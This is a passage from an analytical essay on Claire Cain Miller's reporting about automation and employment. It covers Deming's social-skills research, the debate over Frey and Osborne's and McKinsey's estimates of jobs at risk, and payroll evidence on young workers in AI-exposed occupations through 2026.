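Baker replied the next day that the paper did nothing to solve the mystery. Productivity has almost always grown faster in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy, so this cannot explain a recent slowdown. Manufacturing productivity growth had also slowed, from an average of 2.9 percent a year between 1950 and 2000 to less than 1.2 percent over the previous decade and less than 0.5 percent over the previous five years. He also repeated his argument that trade was the main cause of the factory job losses after 2000.

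Baker is right about productivity, but the mistake is Miller's. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not claim to have explained the slowdown, and their data end in 2007, before most of the weak decade Baker describes. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers raised GDP by only 0.13 percent, which suggests that the country had too few robots to noticeably affect national productivity figures. Their 2020 paper supports a narrower version of Miller's claim, since they found that industries that adopted more robots had faster growth in output and in output per worker, even as they employed fewer people.

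## Skills, remedies and the turn to office work, 2015 to 2023

Miller's articles on robots and trade dealt mainly with factory jobs that had already disappeared. She also reported on which kinds of work might last and how people could prepare for it. In 2015 she drew on research that pointed to jobs requiring social skills as the ones likely to last. By August 2023 generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, had changed which jobs seemed most at risk, and her coverage was headlined *In Reversal Because of A.I., Office Jobs Are Now More at Risk*.

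### Social skills and teamwork

Miller wrote in The New York Times in October 2015 that machines could perform surgery, drive cars and serve food, but "they have no social skills." Her article, *Why What You Learned in Preschool Is Crucial at Work*, relied mainly on a working paper by the Harvard economist David Deming, *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2015).

Deming used O*NET, a US Labor Department survey that asks workers what their occupations require. He scored each occupation for math and for social skills, averaging its ratings for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness to get the social skills score. He then tracked how employment shifted between occupations. From 1980 to 2012, the use of social skills in the average job rose by 24 percent and the use of math by about 11 percent. Nearly all of the rise in social skills came before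 2000. After that, the use of social skills grew by only about 2 percent, while the use of math declined. Deming used ratings from 1998 throughout, so his figures leave out any change in the social skills that each occupation required.

He also sorted occupations into four groups by whether they ranked above or below the median in math and in social skills. Occupations high in both grew at every wage level and generally had the largest pay increases. Those high in math but low in social skills did worst, and their share of employment fell for all but the very best-paid. Miller reported that only occupations requiring both cognitive and social skills had seen consistent wage growth since 2000, which matches the paper. In a later NBER summary, *The Value of Soft Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming wrote that social-skill occupations' share of all US jobs grew by nearly 12 percentage points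 between 1980 and 2012.

His explanation is a model in which coworkers trade tasks. Suppose Jones and Smith produce research papers, each of which needs one unit of data analysis and one of writing. In a given period, Jones can do six units of analysis or three of writing, and Smith can do three units of analysis or six of writing. Working alone, each finishes two papers, for a total of four. If Jones does all the analysis and Smith all the writing, they finish six.

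Some of the work people hand over is wasted, however, because they misunderstand each other. If half of it is wasted, the two are back to four papers, the same as if they worked alone. If only a quarter is wasted, they finish about 5.1. In the model, social skill is whatever reduces this waste. Social skill is worth more to productive workers, because perfect cooperation between two people who each worked twice as fast would gain them four extra papers instead of two. This is why math and social skills pay best in combination.

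The paper explains why employers value social skills but does not show that schools can teach them, a limit noted in the NBER's summary, also titled *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2015). Deming suggested only that social skills might explain why some early-childhood programs raise earnings long after their effect on test scores has faded. Miller's source for the claim that schools can teach such skills was James Heckman, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who had studied traits like dependability and perseverance. Those traits overlap only partly with the ability to work with others, which Deming measured. Miller's suggestion that schools might need to change was reasonable, but Deming's evidence does not establish it.

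The article's claims about machines have aged less well than its claims about people. Deming noted that computer programs had failed to pass for human in a five-minute written conversation, and chatbots can now hold far longer ones. Miller wrote that machines "still lack" social skills, which allowed for change, but readers could easily miss the "still". In *Importance of Emotional Intelligence* (2015), a blog post signed "Joe", the head of an Atlanta school summarized the article as showing that technology "most likely will never" replace skills like nuanced decision-making. Deming's model is less vulnerable than either claim because it concerns the effort of coordinating people. It still applies wherever people work in teams, even if software can hold a conversation.

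### "How to Beat the Robots"

Three weeks before her article on the robot study, Miller (2017) wrote about remedies in *How to beat the robots*. She left open whether automation would create better jobs or "put us all out of work" and asked what the government could do in the meantime. She grouped the proposals under five headings: education, new jobs, the safety net, changes to how people work, and a larger share of profits for workers.

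Her sources covered much of the political spectrum. Gregory Mankiw, a Harvard economist, said the best response was to raise workers' skills. Robert Reich, labor secretary under Bill Clinton, wanted to expand the earned-income tax credit, which tops up low wages, and eventually give everyone a basic income. Jared Bernstein, formerly Joe Biden's chief economist, favored having the government create jobs directly. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, said technology concentrated wealth "beyond any acceptable level" and would require some form of redistribution.

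Miller gave the main objection to most proposals and often judged their political chances. She called universal basic income "fanciful" in the United States and said that raising college graduation rates enough seemed far-fetched when only a third of Americans had bachelor's degrees. On government retraining, she quoted Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who said both parties had concluded that it didn't work because "people are not that malleable." Her assessments make the article more useful than a list of ideas, but it contains little evidence on which policies succeed. The main exception is a Georgetown review of 40 subsidized employment programs over 40 years, which found that the programs improved workers' skills and reduced their reliance on public benefits.

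The article compared two occupations to show why moving displaced workers into growing fields is not enough. Machinists, whose occupation was shrinking, earned a median of $19.50 an hour, while home health aides, who were in growing demand, earned $10.50. A machinist who made the move would lose 46 percent of their hourly pay, and the Obama administration had proposed wage insurance to cover such losses. Lawrence Katz, who had told Miller in December that automation mattered far more than trade, pointed out that care work did not have to pay so little.

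Miller passed on experts' advice that schools teach "technical skills, like coding and statistics" along with skills that still gave people an edge over machines, such as creativity and collaboration. The research she had reported in 2015 supported that combination but gave little support to technical skills alone. Deming listed statisticians among the occupations high in math and low in social skills, the group that had done worst. He also named software developers among the well-educated routine occupations that had either lost jobs between 2000 and 2012 or grown much more slowly than in the 1990s. Miller added that, since no one knew which jobs machines would take later, flexibility and knowing how to learn new things might be the most important skills to learn.

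### What the forecasts count

*How to Beat the Robots* gives no estimate of how many jobs were at risk and does not mention the best-known one, the 47 percent calculated by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. In December 2016, Miller had used McKinsey's figure of 45 percent, which is close to theirs but measures something different.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne started with 70 occupations they felt confident about. Together with machine-learning researchers, they labeled each one yes or no according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data. They used a statistical model to relate these labels to nine O*NET ratings of skills that were hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and then to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data. Occupations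 above 70 percent, which they classed as high risk, employed 47 percent of American workers, or about 65 million people.

Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it classify the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the test used their own judgments as the correct answers, so the score shows only that those judgments followed a consistent pattern, not that they were right about the future.

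McKinsey Quarterly's *Four fundamentals of workplace automation* argued that focusing on whole occupations is misleading. Its researchers divided work into roughly 2,000 activities and compared the requirements of each with 18 capabilities, from fine motor skills to sensing emotion. Existing technology could handle 45 percent of the activities but fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations.

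Later studies of generative AI usually measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or assist with. One widely reported estimate is that 80 percent of American workers have jobs in which language models would affect at least a tenth of the tasks. *No Jobs for Humans*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites it as a reason for optimism, because AI could make people more productive at the rest of their work.

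| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% | Share of workers in occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 70 percent |
| McKinsey Quarterly | 45% | Share of paid activities that existing technology could do |
| *No Jobs for Humans* | 80% | Share of workers for whom language models would affect at least a tenth of tasks |

In a country where everyone spent half the working day on tasks a machine could do, McKinsey's approach would give 50 percent. The exposure measure would give 100 percent, since everyone would be above the one-tenth threshold. The rule Frey and Osborne used to label their 70 occupations would give zero, because a machine could not do all of anyone's job.

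None of these figures predicts how many jobs will disappear. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to forecast the future mix of occupations, and they left out any new jobs that technology might create. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, also does not treat exposure as a forecast of displacement, because customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need someone to be accountable, and lower prices may raise demand enough for employment to grow. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but bank tellers are an example of the last effect, since their numbers rose for decades alongside cash machines.

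Estimates of jobs at risk also vary widely with the method. According to The Journalist's Resource, a 2016 White House report estimated that machines could make between 9 and 47 percent of American jobs irrelevant within two decades.

Frey and Osborne's forecast is hard to test because they described what would become technically possible over "perhaps a decade or two." High employment since 2013 shows that the 47 percent figure was not a count of imminent job losses, but it does not refute the forecast. *No Jobs for Humans* reports that of 11 occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified as at risk, including translators and financial advisers, nine grew between 2008 and 2018. Those figures predate generative AI, so they are weak evidence about translators now.

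Their ranking of occupations is easier to judge, and its record is mixed. They expected creative and social work to resist automation for decades because they thought programmers could not specify what makes an idea valuable or a reply appropriate. Generative AI learned to write and converse from examples, without anyone specifying the rules. But they also put most office support workers in the first wave of automation and wrote that software engineers' work might soon be largely automatable. McKinsey estimated that the automatable share would rise by 13 points, to 58 percent, if machines came to understand language as well as the median person, which language models have since done.

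### Office jobs "now more at risk"

Attention moved from factories to offices because of how the newer systems learn. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) describe AI as a technology for making predictions from patterns in data. It can predict the next phrase in an office document, or legal liability from the language of a contract.

The August 2023 headline used the word "reversal" because automation had for decades mostly harmed people with less education, especially men in factories. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* describes a model that supports the headline. The model projects that over five to ten years AI will reduce demand for white-collar work relative to other work, and for highly educated workers relative to less educated ones. However, it projects the largest fall in jobs that require an average level of education.

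The reversal is clearer for professionals such as lawyers, whose jobs had recently seemed safe, than for clerical workers. Computers had been replacing routine office work for decades, and one of the jobs that Sherry Johnson, the worker who opens Miller's December 2016 article, lost to machines was in filing. In 2026 economists were still worried that the public had overlooked clerical workers. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that back-office jobs were "anchor jobs for families and households" and deserved more attention than a few high-status careers were getting. Women have more at stake in office automation than they did in factory automation. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, find that women tend to work in occupations more exposed to AI than men do.

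According to MIT (2023), the article included Autor among its sources and also described how AI might create opportunities for workers with less formal education. A month later, Frey and Osborne told Fortune (2023) that AI could let less skilled people enter an occupation, which would increase competition and lower wages, as Uber had done to taxi drivers. A count of jobs would not show the newcomers' gains or the possible losses of people who had trained for years. Frey and Osborne declined to publish a new estimate of jobs at risk because generative AI still needed a person to supervise it.

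### Young workers after ChatGPT

Payroll records provide some of the most detailed evidence on whether workers exposed to AI are losing jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, who told Miller in 2017 that "we are far from the end of work,"

later studied monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, with two colleagues in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, such as software engineering and customer service, had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them.

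In the team's data through June 2026, employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers still had no comparable gap, and overall employment remained strong.

The 19 percent gap compares employment in more and less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. The gap would also be about 19 percent if employment rose by 10 percent in less exposed jobs and fell by 11 percent in exposed ones. Some people who would once have become programmers may be working in other fields. As with the local estimates for industrial robots, a comparison between groups cannot show how many jobs the country has lost.

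Some economists doubt that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026), in *The Trouble with Timing*, object that the decline began in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and that almost half of it had occurred by June 2023. Few employers could have reorganized their work around a new chatbot in seven months. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes a sequence that fits those dates better, in which companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, cut back in 2023, and then found they could manage with fewer. They began to rely on AI for further savings, or to expect that they soon could, only in 2025 and 2026.

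Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a company that cut staff across the board would not produce the gap. The result also held when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. But a company that stops hiring mainly shuts out people at the start of their careers, and it may have overhired most in the office work that counts as exposed. The timing objection is strong for the first year, but it explains less well why young workers had still not caught up by mid-2026, when AI was far more capable and widely used.

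The age pattern may also depend on the data used. In household survey figures comparing the winter of 2022–23 with the winter of 2024–25, higher exposure is associated with lower employment among workers over 50 as well as those under 30.

Other skeptics question whether AI is displacing many workers. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says most people he knows in the technology industry take mass displacement on faith. In *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, Potts (2026) reports that research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found less change in workplaces than the industry had advertised, though the article's summary includes the qualifier "for now." In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggested that AI would take over many tasks within jobs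 but perhaps not the jobs themselves. These arguments are compatible with the payroll study, because employers can hire fewer young people in a few exposed occupations without much effect on total employment.

Miller's 2017 advice mattered most for the young workers in the payroll study. Those aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were roughly 13 to 16 when she reported that schools should teach coding, and software engineering is now one of the most exposed professions. This suggests that technical training protects beginners less than the experts had expected. Experienced workers in the same occupations have kept their jobs, but beginners can gain that experience only if someone hires them. Coding may still raise a person's pay, which the study doesn't measure because it tracks only employment by occupation.
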